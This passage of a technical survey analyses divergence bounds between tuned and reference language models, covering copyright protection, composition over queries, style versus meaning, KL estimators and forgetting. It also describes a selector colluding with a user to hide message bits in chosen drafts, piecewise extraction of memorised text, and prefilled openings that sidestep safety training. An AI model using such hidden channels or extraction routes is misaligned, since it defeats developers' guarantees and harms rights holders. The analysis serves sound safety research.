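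The limits in the table apply only to one exact text at the start of an answer. Nobody can add up the probabilities of every slightly altered version, so a copyright holder has to sample outputs instead. With 64 drafts per answer, if 19,200 draws from the anchor contain no near-copy of a work, the copyright holder can conclude with 95% confidence that near-copies of it appear in fewer than 1% of served answers. This holds only for the prompt tested. In one check, Llama-3.1-70B reproduced nothing when given 14 tokens of a book it had memorised, but copied from 31 of 50 passages when given 150 tokens.

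Vijayavallabh tried to make selection fail by letting a model that had memorised 100 passages choose the draft. With vetted anchors, this produced no near-copies of the passages, even with 256 drafts. When the anchors were deliberately trained on the passages, choosing among 64 drafts raised the copying rate by a factor of up to 7, within the guarantee's limit of 64. How well the guarantee protects against copying therefore depends on the anchor, and the largest anchor that passed the vetting had 7 billion parameters.

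Selection also takes a lot of computation. On a server that runs only the anchor, producing 64 drafts took 21.8 times as much computation as producing one answer with anchored decoding. When Vijayavallabh gave both methods the same computation, selection produced worse answers. Selection also can't supply knowledge the anchor lacks. On trivia questions, selection scored 19% and anchored decoding scored 62%, though anchored decoding needed k = 20, a setting at which it served the stronger model.

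On ordinary prompts, language-model judges rated selection better than a single draft, but the main judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders for only about a third of the comparisons. When the stronger model was prompted in chat format, anchored decoding with a vacuous guarantee produced better answers than selection.

### Many queries

Given the conversation so far, each selected reply is at most n times as likely as it is under the anchor. Over m replies these factors multiply, so the whole transcript is at most nᵐ times as likely, and the budget is m log n. This holds even if the user reads every reply before writing the next query.

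The budget gives a much stronger guarantee when the forbidden text has to appear in a single reply. The chance that at least one of 10,000 replies contains a typical 50-token window is at most 10,000 × 64 × e^(−159.8), which is below 10⁻⁶³. But if a user collects the passage in pieces over several replies, only the budget for the whole transcript applies. With 64 drafts per reply, the resulting bound is vacuous after 38 queries. For a one-in-a-million harm spread over several replies, it is vacuous from the fourth query.

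Using the whole budget this way requires a selector that colludes with the user, for example by choosing drafts that encode a hidden message. Vijayavallabh fit 3.97 of a possible 6 bits of such a message into each reply. A cruder attack, which tried to extend a passage by one token per query, recovered none of 100 windows in 50 queries, although the bound was already vacuous for 88 of them. A developer who trusts the selector can therefore worry less about the limit of 38 queries, but the theorem does not justify relaxing it.

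Near-access-freeness adds up in the same way if one fixed k holds for every prompt and limits the density ratio. After m queries, the transcript is at most 2^(mk) times as likely as under the safe model. When researchers say that the property does not compose, they mean that the limit for one query doesn't carry over to many. Aloni Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that this can be disastrous. (This is a different researcher from the Cohen of the previous section.)

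In his construction, the safe model ignores its prompt and writes random bits. Suppose k is 8 bits and the training data contain a text of 1,000 bytes. When the prompt is a number, the trained model returns the byte at that position. The safe model would produce the same byte by chance once in 256 tries, so every reply stays within the limit of 2⁸. A user who asks for each position in turn recovers the whole text after 1,000 queries, without knowing anything about it beforehand.

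A smaller k only slows this down. If k is 0.1 bits, the model can return the correct bit 53.6% of the time, and the user can repeat each question and take the majority answer. About 4,500 repetitions per bit are enough to recover a text of 1,000 bits with 99% confidence.

Experiments on image generators also show that repeated queries can weaken a copyright defence. Cohen describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that repeats a prompt and keeps the image closest to a target. This raised the rate of infringing images from 0.40% to 13.64% with the target's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with specially chosen prompts. The defence they tested differed from the one Vyas and colleagues analysed because it fixed the share of images to accept instead of the threshold. The attacker also had to know the target, so the experiments are weaker evidence about users who copy by accident.

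### One prompt can be enough

The method that takes the smaller of two probabilities has no fixed k. Its guarantee depends on how much the two models' output probabilities differ for a given prompt, and Cohen shows that this can leave a work with no protection.

Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying ideas, so a user may freely describe a work's ideas in a prompt. Cohen imagines a training algorithm that stores each work in a table under a description of its ideas. The trained model outputs the work when a prompt matches its description, and otherwise answers normally. A developer splits the data in two, trains one such model on each half, and combines them into a protected model. The protected model gives each text the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a prompt describes the ideas of a book that appears only in the first half.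 The first model outputs the book with certainty, so it gives every other text zero probability. The second model was not trained on the book but still gives its text a tiny probability. The book is therefore the only text whose smaller probability is above zero, and after rescaling the protected model outputs it every time.

The theorem about the method still holds, because k for this prompt equals the book's surprisal under the second model, but a bound that large doesn't rule out reproducing the book. A developer could check k for each prompt and refuse to answer when it is too large. The same construction can make the version that rejects drafts above a fixed threshold search forever without finding an acceptable answer.

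The lookup table is artificial, and Cohen accepts that near-access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings, but he objects to treating it as a sufficient definition of protection. He calls a training method tainted if some fixed strategy, given only a work's ideas, can copy from any training set with probability above 99%. A user following that strategy can't be blamed, since nobody could know the works in every possible training set.

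His alternative allows any number of queries and compares the user's final product with what the same user would produce in an imagined clean room, where the training data omits a work and everything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, in the clean room, they have at most a β chance of producing something substantially similar to the omitted work. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any protected work with the real model.

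Cohen proves that differentially private training can meet this definition. Such training limits how much any one training item can change the probabilities of the models it might produce. Adding or removing an item multiplies the probability of any set of models by at most e^ε, apart from a small additional failure probability δ. The limit applies to the trained model itself, so it covers everything a user does with the model afterwards, and the budget does not grow with the number of queries. If the data give access to N copyrighted works, κ can be as low as

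(e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

The theorem requires that no protected work's expression appear in more than one training item. When N is large, it also requires users to be extremely careful. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, someone who accepts a 10% risk of copying in a wedding toast needs β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. (Cohen gives roughly 10⁻⁶, but the formula implies the smaller figure.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, so the theorem may only just cover even the toast. Nobody can check a user's β. Cohen considers the approach more promising for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items than for pretraining.

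Legal scholars have objected to near-access-freeness on other grounds. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that the same text might have come from somewhere else. Elkin-Koren and colleagues point out that quotations and derivative works spread protected expression across many documents, which undermines any guarantee based on removing a single document.

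Chiba-Okabe (2024), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety*, distinguishes the chance that a model will infringe from whether a particular output does. A small k helps keep that chance low if the safe model rarely produces similar works. In court, the judge or jury can compare the output with the copyrighted work directly, and the rarity of similar outputs is no evidence that these two works differ. Likewise, a low probability of harmful instructions may justify releasing a model but gives no reason to think an answer it has already given is harmless.

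A tight limit can make it harder to prove that a developer used a work. Suppose other evidence suggests a 30% chance that a model was trained on a certain book. By Chiba-Okabe's formula, if training on the book can raise the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^0.1, finding even a word-for-word copy in the model's output raises that chance to at most 32%. If the factor is e^5, the same copy could raise it to 98%. Chiba-Okabe considers this loss of transparency ethically questionable.

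### After an unlikely opening

A limit on whole outputs can hold while the model behaves very differently from the reference after a particular opening. Vijayavallabh gives an example with two tokens, each 0 or 1. The reference almost always writes 00. It starts with 1 once in a million outputs, and only one in a thousand of those outputs has 1 as its second token. A selector draws two outputs and prefers 11 to 00, and 00 to 10.

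| Output | Reference | Selected from two draws |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.999999 | 0.999999998 |
| 10 | 9.99 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.98 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 11 | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

As the theorem guarantees, no output has become more than twice as likely. But the selector returns 10 only when both draws are 10, so an output that starts with 1 is now nearly always 11. The probability that a second 1 follows the first has risen from 0.1% to 99.95%, a factor of about 1,000. With more extreme numbers, the factor can be made arbitrarily large.

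The example comes from a reviewer of the preprint, whose earlier draft claimed a limit for any short window given all the text before it. That limit would have been a factor of 4 for the second token in the example, which disproved the claim. The corrected theorem counts from the start of the block in which the window begins. Vijayavallabh had also studied block-by-block selection. With 64 drafts per 10-token block, this method has a budget of 83 nats for 200 tokens, and language-model judges preferred its results to those of a single choice among whole drafts.

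Trained models have the same gap. The chain rule weights the divergence after an opening by how often the tuned model writes that opening. If the model writes an opening once in a million answers, a divergence of 1,000 nats from the reference after that opening adds only 0.001 nats to the total.

This does little harm if the opening arises only from the model's own sampling, because the harm then remains rare. But some interfaces let users write the first words of the model's reply, and a user who writes the rare opening gets the altered behaviour every time. In long conversations and agent tasks, much of the text that the model continues comes from users, web pages and software tools. A budget measured on complete test transcripts gives no assurance about a transcript that somebody has steered into an unusual state.

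Applying the limit separately to each reply closes part of the gap. If each reply is selected from n drafts by the reference model, it is at most n times as likely as it would be under that model given the same conversation, however strange the conversation is. But the reference model may itself continue a strange conversation badly, and the limits still add up across replies. After 100 replies with 64 drafts each, the total limit is 416 nats, more than twice the surprisal of a typical 50-token window.

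Vijayavallabh also built a decoder that limits the density ratio of every span of up to 50 tokens, given all the text before it, so the limit also covers unlikely openings inside an answer. With a limit of 40 nats per span, the decoder reproduced none of the 100 memorised passages in a test. In the main comparison, its answers improved on the anchor's less than half as much as selection's did. A 40-nat limit still caps the probability of a typical 50-token window at about 10⁻⁵², but it allows other events to become up to 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely. It would therefore give no protection against a harm that the reference produces once in a billion answers.

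## Changes of style and changes of substance at the same distance

All the limits so far compare the probabilities of texts without regard to their meaning. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model open every answer with "Right, let's take this slowly", a phrase the reference uses once in a million answers, and then continue as the reference would after that opening. The KL divergence from the reference is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. If the opening doesn't affect the advice that follows, nothing important has changed.

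Suppose a user asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and the reference model answers "yes" 40% of the time. A tuned model that always answers "yes" has a divergence of only log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, but it could lead someone to eat a poisonous mushroom.

A change of style can also be exactly as large as a change of substance. The table compares two tuned models on the mushroom question.

| Answer | Reference | Always a full sentence | Always "yes" |
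|---|---|---|---|
| Yes. | 0.24 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Yes, it is safe. | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No. | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| No, it isn't safe. | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0 |

Both tuned models have a KL divergence of 0.92 nats, a total variation distance of 0.6 and a largest density ratio of 2.5. If we pair each output's reference probability with its tuned probability, we get the same four pairs for both models, in a different order. Any measure computed from those pairs alone is therefore the same for both models.

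### Grouping texts by meaning

The probability of a text is the probability of its meaning times the probability of its wording given that meaning. The chain rule from the previous section therefore applies to meaning and wording just as it does to successive tokens:

KL(texts) = KL(meanings) + average KL(wordings, given the meaning)

The last term is never negative, so grouping texts by meaning can't increase the divergence. The same is true of any other way of grouping texts, by the data-processing inequality, which also gave the upper bound for best-of-n. All 0.92 nats come from wording for the model that always writes full sentences, and from meaning for the model that always says "yes".

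Grouping can't increase the largest density ratio or the total variation distance either, because every group is an event and both measures are already maximums over all events.

A small text-level distance therefore limits the change in meaning. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is 0.02 nats, the probability of any given meaning can differ by at most 10 percentage points. But a large distance isn't enough to show that the meaning changed, since the difference may be entirely in wording.

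A small distance can change the model's usual answer if the reference model's probability is split between answers. Within 0.1 nats, the probability of "yes" can rise from 40% to 62%, making it the more common answer. If the developer always serves the most likely answer, a rise from 49% to 51%, a distance of 0.0008 nats, changes every answer served. The inequality doesn't prevent this because it applies to sampled answers, and choosing the most likely answer depends on the whole distribution.

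Averaging over tokens makes such changes even harder to notice. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) bounds the average advantage of a test that examines only the next k tokens at positions throughout an n-token text. The advantage is the difference between how often the test accepts one model's tokens and the other's, and its average is at most √(KL × k/2n). If the mushroom answer runs to 500 tokens and only the probability of the opening "yes" or "no" has changed, a test of single tokens can have an average advantage of at most 3%.

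### One wording and all its paraphrases

A harmful instruction remains harmful when reworded, so a safety argument about the probability of that instruction has to include its paraphrases. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different wordings of one concept, such as "computer" and "PC", split its probability. Each wording can then look unlikely even if the concept is not.

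The effect is much stronger in long texts. Suppose a set of instructions has 40 places where either of two words would work equally well. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, versions. If the reference gives each version a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, it produces one of them in 1.1% of its answers.

| | One exact wording | All 2⁴⁰ wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.1% |
| Surprisal, nats | 32.2 | 4.5 |
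| Limit under a ratio cap of 64 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 70% |
| Limit from the simple formula with 5 nats of KL | 18% | none |

A developer who looked up the probability of one version would conclude that the reference model almost never gives these instructions. Blocking that version would achieve nothing, because the model could use any of the others. Copyright guarantees about near-verbatim copying largely avoid this problem, but a ban on dangerous advice has to cover every way of giving it.

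### Taking closeness of meaning into account

Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, propose replacing the KL penalty with one that depends on how similar tokens are. In their example, three models describe a picture of a small cat. The reference says "cat", one tuned model says "kitten" and another says "table". If the reference never uses "kitten" or "table", KL is infinite for both tuned models.

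The Wasserstein distance instead depends on how much each pair of tokens differs, and is the lowest average difference over all couplings. If "cat" and "kitten" differ by 0.1 and "cat" and "table" by 0.9, the two models are at distances of 0.1 and 0.9. When every pair of different tokens differs by 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance.

Na and colleagues got better results with this penalty than with KL in their own experiments. But the penalty compares one token at a time, so it can miss how much a single "not" changes an answer. Like total variation, it is also a weak limit on rare harms, because if the largest cost is 1, moving 1% of the probability to a new answer adds at most 0.01 to the distance.

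### Distances between sets of text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, ideally so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. MAUVE, a widely used score, compares two sets of texts by embedding them all, sorting the embeddings into clusters and counting how many texts from each set fall in each cluster. It then measures the KL divergence of each set's cluster frequencies from mixtures of the two, and summarises the results as a score from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (indistinguishable).

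Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, found that the MAUVE score varies with the number of texts and clusters. Standard MAUVE takes each text's embedding from its last token, and it failed to detect random tokens that replaced the originals at the start of a text. This is a serious weakness when an answer opens with "yes" or "no".

Style can also largely determine the score. *GEMCo* (2026), a project on a releasable substitute for private counselling data, split one real data set at its median message length and found a MAUVE of only 0.06 between the short and long halves. A reader could easily take a score that low as evidence of a complete change of subject, though short and long messages may also differ in content.

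Kornhardt and colleagues propose an alternative, SOL, which uses the network's internal state at every token instead of only the last. It projects these states onto many random directions and compares the sorted results. They tested it against people's rankings of eight GPT-2 setups by how human-like the texts seemed. With the same embedding network, SOL's rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.88 and MAUVE's was 0.86. With a newer network, SOL's was 0.95. People also rated how interesting and sensible the texts were, but not whether they were true or safe.

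Embeddings may follow wording more closely than facts. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, gave a small embedding model 8,327 source texts, each with one variant that copied the source almost word for word but changed a fact, such as replacing magnesium with beryllium, and another that kept the facts but changed the style. The model placed the variant with the wrong fact closer to the source than the restyled one 99.58% of the time. After training to correct this, it still did so about 71% of the time.

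The test was hard because the faithful rewrites were on average about five times as long as the sources, and longer rewrites scored worse. Even for the quarter of sources whose rewrites had grown least, the altered copies were closer to the source on average than the rewrites were. The result comes from one model with 80 million parameters, so larger ones may do better. But a safety argument that relies on an embedding distance needs evidence that the distance changes when the facts that matter change.

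Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, compared embedding distance with estimated KL for eight instruction-tuned models. To calculate the embedding distance, they drew ten answers per prompt from each model, averaged the similarity between two models' answers and subtracted that average from 1. Pairs with a larger KL tended to have a larger embedding distance. This would be expected if models that differ more usually differ in both wording and content, and it doesn't rule out a tuned model that changes only one of them. This embedding distance is also above zero for two identical models whenever their answers vary.

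### Divergence over judged categories

A developer who knows which behaviour matters can have a judge score both models' answers for it and compare the scores. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a sequential test. Both models answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how the two models differ and bets on the next pair. As in the detection game described earlier, a running total grows when the bets succeed, and the test raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α. The developer can also set a tolerance so that small changes don't count.

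Researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during the process. For Llama-3-8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 answers per trial and keeping false alarms below 5%.

The test can't detect changes that don't affect the scores. A model that began giving wrong doses in polite language would pass a toxicity audit. The test is also slow to detect rare harms, since no single prompt can double the running total. With α = 0.05, it needs at least five prompts to raise an alarm. If the only change is a toxic answer once in 10,000 prompts, detecting it would take tens of thousands of prompts.

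### Semantic clustering of answers

For questions with short answers, a developer can group the answers without choosing the categories in advance. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many answers to a question and have a strong language model reduce each to a short standard form. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" then count as one answer, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings.

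They used these probabilities to test whether the models were calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or sentence. Models instruction-tuned with reinforcement learning were not reliably calibrated. If fine-tuning had changed only the wording, the probabilities of the grouped answers would have stayed the same, and so would the calibration.

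Such a change can be small in KL. Raising the probability of the most common answer from 70% to 95% adds only 0.20 nats if the other answers keep their proportions. If that answer is right 70% of the time, the model has become badly overconfident.

Reducing an answer to a word or two discards any warnings, reasons and instructions in it. A page of medical advice has no single standard form, and two pages that recommend the same drug may differ in the dose. A small divergence measured over groups of answers doesn't limit changes within a group, so the data-processing inequality doesn't help here. For a safety argument, the groups need to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, and the judge needs to sort answers into them reliably.

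### Learning style and forgetting semantics

Training a model on style might still change its substance, even if a developer could separate the two perfectly. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a deliberately simple model. Each prompt is a list of numbers, and the correct answer is one of two classes, depending on which side of a fixed boundary the prompt falls. Each class contains several tokens that mean the same thing, such as "4" and "four". The model scores each token by multiplying the prompt's numbers by that token's weights and adding the results. It then answers with the highest-scoring token.

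In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the teacher always answers correctly but prefers some correct tokens to others. Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) rewards every token in the correct class equally. Liang and colleagues split the weights into a class average, which carries the meaning, and each token's deviation from that average, which carries the style. For the same model and prompt, both methods move the difference between the class averages in the same direction.

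RFT and SFT differ in their effect on style. If all the tokens in a class start out equally likely, exact RFT updates change their probabilities together, so no preference among them develops. SFT makes the tokens the teacher uses most more likely. If the prompts in a task share a feature unrelated to the correct answer, SFT also associates those tokens with that feature, which can then make the wrong class more likely.

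Suppose the correct class and the wrong class each have six tokens. Every token in the correct class scores 1.0. In the wrong class, the teacher's favourite scores 1.3 and the other five score 0.7, for an average of 0.8. The correct class has 54% of the total probability, but the model answers with the teacher's favourite because it has the highest score of any single token. Holtzman and colleagues' problem of divided probability has the same form. Adding up the probabilities within each class would fix this particular error.

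Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can cause such errors on both an old task and a new one, even though the model starts with perfect accuracy and every demonstration is correct. RFT keeps perfect accuracy on both. The proof assumes unlimited data, no initial style preference and a teacher whose preference is stronger in one class than in the other. Continued SFT with small enough steps eventually removes the errors.

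In simulations with eight sequential tasks and six tokens per class, SFT forgot some of the earlier tasks at every learning rate, while RFT with nearly exact updates forgot nothing. With only 25 prompts per task, RFT also made errors, but fewer than SFT at each learning rate. The gap between SFT and RFT under nearly exact updates disappeared when the teacher had no preferences or the prompts had no shared feature, which supports the proposed mechanism.

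The mechanism could operate in a full language model, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does. Real answers have many tokens, and fine-tuning changes how the network represents prompts, which the theorem assumes is fixed. Pretrained models also give some wordings higher probability than others from the start. RFT updates each token in proportion to its current probability, so it would then change style too. Liang and colleagues cite experiments on larger models in which, when the inputs shifted, SFT on correct demonstrations harmed performance and RFT improved it, but those experiments don't isolate style as the cause.

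## How far fine-tuning moves models in practice

To use any of these bounds, a developer needs to measure how far a model has moved from its base. No one can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Developers estimate it by sampling answers from the tuned model and averaging a quantity calculated from only the two models' probabilities for each sampled token.

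### Estimating KL from samples

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied the two most common formulas. Let r be the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the tuned model's, which is the inverse of the density ratio. The formulas are

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

Adding up the results for every token gives an estimate for the whole answer. The table applies both formulas to the ladder question, treating each answer as one token.

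| Answer | Tuned probability | r | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a longer ladder | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Hire a roofer | 0.20 | 1.50 | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| Use a pole from the ground | 0.06 | 3.17 | −1.15 | 1.01 |
| Stand the ladder on a table | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Average over the tuned model's answers | | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both formulas average 0.14 nats, the true divergence, so both are unbiased. K3 adds the term r − 1, which averages zero and cancels part of the noise in K1. K3's standard deviation is half of K1's here, so it needs about a quarter as many samples for the same precision.

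K3 can underestimate the divergence when the tuned model has stopped producing outputs that the reference still produces. In the earlier example, the reference refuses 5% of borderline requests and the tuned model never does. The true divergence is 0.051 nats, and K1 gives exactly that on every sample. K3 gives 0.0013, because r is 0.95 for every answer the tuned model still writes, so r − 1 no longer averages zero. A real model would still refuse with some tiny probability, which makes K3 unbiased in theory, but the correction would come from refusals too rare to turn up in a sample.

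In training, the developer must also choose whether to subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training directly minimises. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, adds it to the loss. The choice matters because a change in the model's parameters affects the average estimate in two ways. It changes the formula's value for texts the model has already sampled, which is the only effect captured when the estimate is in the loss. It also changes which texts the model will sample next, which is the only effect captured when the estimate is in the reward.

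For K1, the first effect averages to zero, because a model can raise the probability of some tokens only by lowering the probability of others by the same total. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model), while putting it in the loss adds noise but, on average, no penalty.

Using the K3 estimator of KL in the loss, as GRPO made popular, acts on average like a penalty on KL(reference ‖ tuned) at each token, which penalizes new outputs very little. If the reference gives a harmful token a probability of one in a million and the tuned model gives it 1%, the intended penalty at that position, based on KL(tuned ‖ reference), is 0.08β, but the effective penalty in training is 0.01β. A bound based on KL(tuned ‖ reference) therefore relies on a quantity that this training doesn't directly restrain.

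Shah and colleagues tried all four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Placement | Average effect on training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty, only noise | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased penalty | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
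| K3 in the loss | Penalty on KL(reference ‖ tuned) at each token | Stable |

Of the two stable settings, K1 in the reward gave more accurate models than K3 in the loss. Its average advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions with Qwen, and 16% and 4% with Llama. We can't infer from higher accuracy which setting left the model closer to its reference, and smaller values of β gave better results in both settings.

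Getting the correct gradient also requires fresh samples. In large training runs, the copy of the model that generates answers often lags several updates behind the copy that learns from them, and then each of the four combinations gives a biased gradient. In Shah and colleagues' tests of this arrangement, the same two combinations remained stable, including in some tests where training without a penalty was unstable.

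### Rare outputs in a small sample

An unbiased estimate of the divergence is correct on average, but a developer usually makes only one, and it can be misleading about the outputs that matter most to the safety argument. Suppose a tuned model recites a 50-token passage in one answer out of 1,000, and the reference gives that passage a surprisal of 160 nats, as was typical in the copyright study. The recitations add about 0.15 nats to the divergence. A developer who samples 100 answers has a 90% chance of seeing no recitations and concluding that the divergence is close to zero. In most other cases, the sample contains one recitation and the estimate is about 1.5 nats.

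A less extreme change is even harder to detect. If fine-tuning raises a harmful answer's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, the divergence rises by less than 0.0005 nats. With a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per answer, the developer would need more than a million samples to reduce the estimate's standard error to that size. A sample that large would contain over 100 of the harmful answers, so counting them would be easier.

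Developers can reduce the noise by computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of using only the sampled token. This captures rare tokens at the positions the sampled texts reached, but not what the model does after an opening that was never sampled.

### Two models on the same text

In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared base models and chat models position by position to see which tokens shift. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response. If so, a user who supplies those tokens avoids much of the training's effect.

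*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) makes a much more detailed comparison for RLVR. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two models that others had trained from it by reinforcement learning. One was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and lets a single update raise a token's probability further. The other, SimpleRL, used more restrictive settings. Each tuned model wrote 32 answers to every problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers then compared the tuned model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position in those answers.

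They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean KL divergence of the two distributions from their average. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. For example, if a token's probability rises from 50% to 90%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.10 nats and KL(tuned ‖ base) is 0.37 nats.

The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The changes still raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 8% to 45% with DAPO and to 26% with SimpleRL. DAPO left most positions nearly unchanged even though its objective did not penalise distance from the base model.

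For their main measurements, Meng and colleagues kept just enough of the most likely tokens at each position to reach a total probability of 0.7, because they had sampled the answers that way. This truncation can hide a large change. Suppose both models give the same token a probability of 0.75, and the tuned model gives the remaining 0.25 to a token to which the base model gave a probability of one in a million. KL(tuned ‖ base) is then 3.1 nats, but the truncated distributions are identical. A user who samples without the cutoff would get the new token a quarter of the time. The changes remained sparse when they used other cutoffs and estimates of the full distributions, so truncation doesn't explain the overall pattern.

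The average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. This partly fits the 2024 claim about first tokens, although these models were trained for mathematics and individual responses had large shifts scattered throughout. SimpleRL mostly changed predictions where the base model was already uncertain, while DAPO also overrode some confident ones.

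Where the models did differ, with a divergence above 0.1, the tuned model's top token was still among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. These figures are relevant to whether RL finds new solutions, but they don't settle it, because a response can be very unlikely under the base model even if each of its tokens is fairly likely.

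When Meng and colleagues made the same comparison for a supervised fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, they found large divergences at many more positions and higher divergence throughout the response. Fine-tuning therefore does not always produce sparse changes.

### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the few large shifts cause the gains, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the two models. In the forward test, the base model generated the answer, but the tuned model supplied the next token wherever the two models' divergence passed a threshold. The base model then continued from that token. The reverse test put base-model tokens into the tuned model's answers. The table excludes swaps where both models would have produced the same token.

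| Problems and tuned model | Direction | Tokens changed per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
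| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Forward | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Reverse | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

With 13 tokens changed per answer, the base model slightly outperformed SimpleRL on the 2025 problems. Accuracy changed gradually as more swaps were allowed, so no single swap accounted for the difference. Many of the base-model tokens that made the tuned model's answers wrong looked like reasonable substitutes to a human reader.

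Part of this result is mathematically guaranteed. If the mixture uses the tuned model's token wherever the per-token KL exceeds ε, its total divergence from the tuned model is at most ε times the number of positions where it keeps the first model's token. With ε of 0.001 and 1,000 such positions, the bound is 1 nat, so the mixture has to behave somewhat like the tuned model. The experiment shows how few swaps this takes. It doesn't show that a developer could get the same gain by editing a few dozen tokens without the tuned model, because that model has to be run at every position to decide which tokens to replace and what to replace them with.

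### Forgetting and distance from the base model

Fine-tuning on one task can damage a model's other abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the damage depends on how far the model moves. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and reinforcement learning, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left the old abilities almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty. With SFT, the model reached similar scores on the new task only when it lost more of its old abilities.

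The best predictor of forgetting was KL(base ‖ tuned), measured on prompts from the new task. A developer can therefore estimate this divergence without knowing which old abilities are at risk. A quadratic function of it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied the relationship more closely in a small image network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different output distributions were perfectly accurate. In this network, the curve accounted for 96% of the variation. KL in the opposite direction accounted for 93%, total variation distance for 80%, and measures of how much the network's weights had changed for at most 58%.

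Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to test directly whether distance from the base model matters more than the training method. They worked out which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the base network's own predictions, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. The results depended more on what the model was trained to imitate than on whether the method was SFT or RL.

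Shenfeld and colleagues also cast doubt on an earlier explanation, based on a 2025 report by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a network's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity in their own runs to bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds small updates away. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. Meng and colleagues measured sparse changes in token probabilities, which are different from sparse changes in weights.

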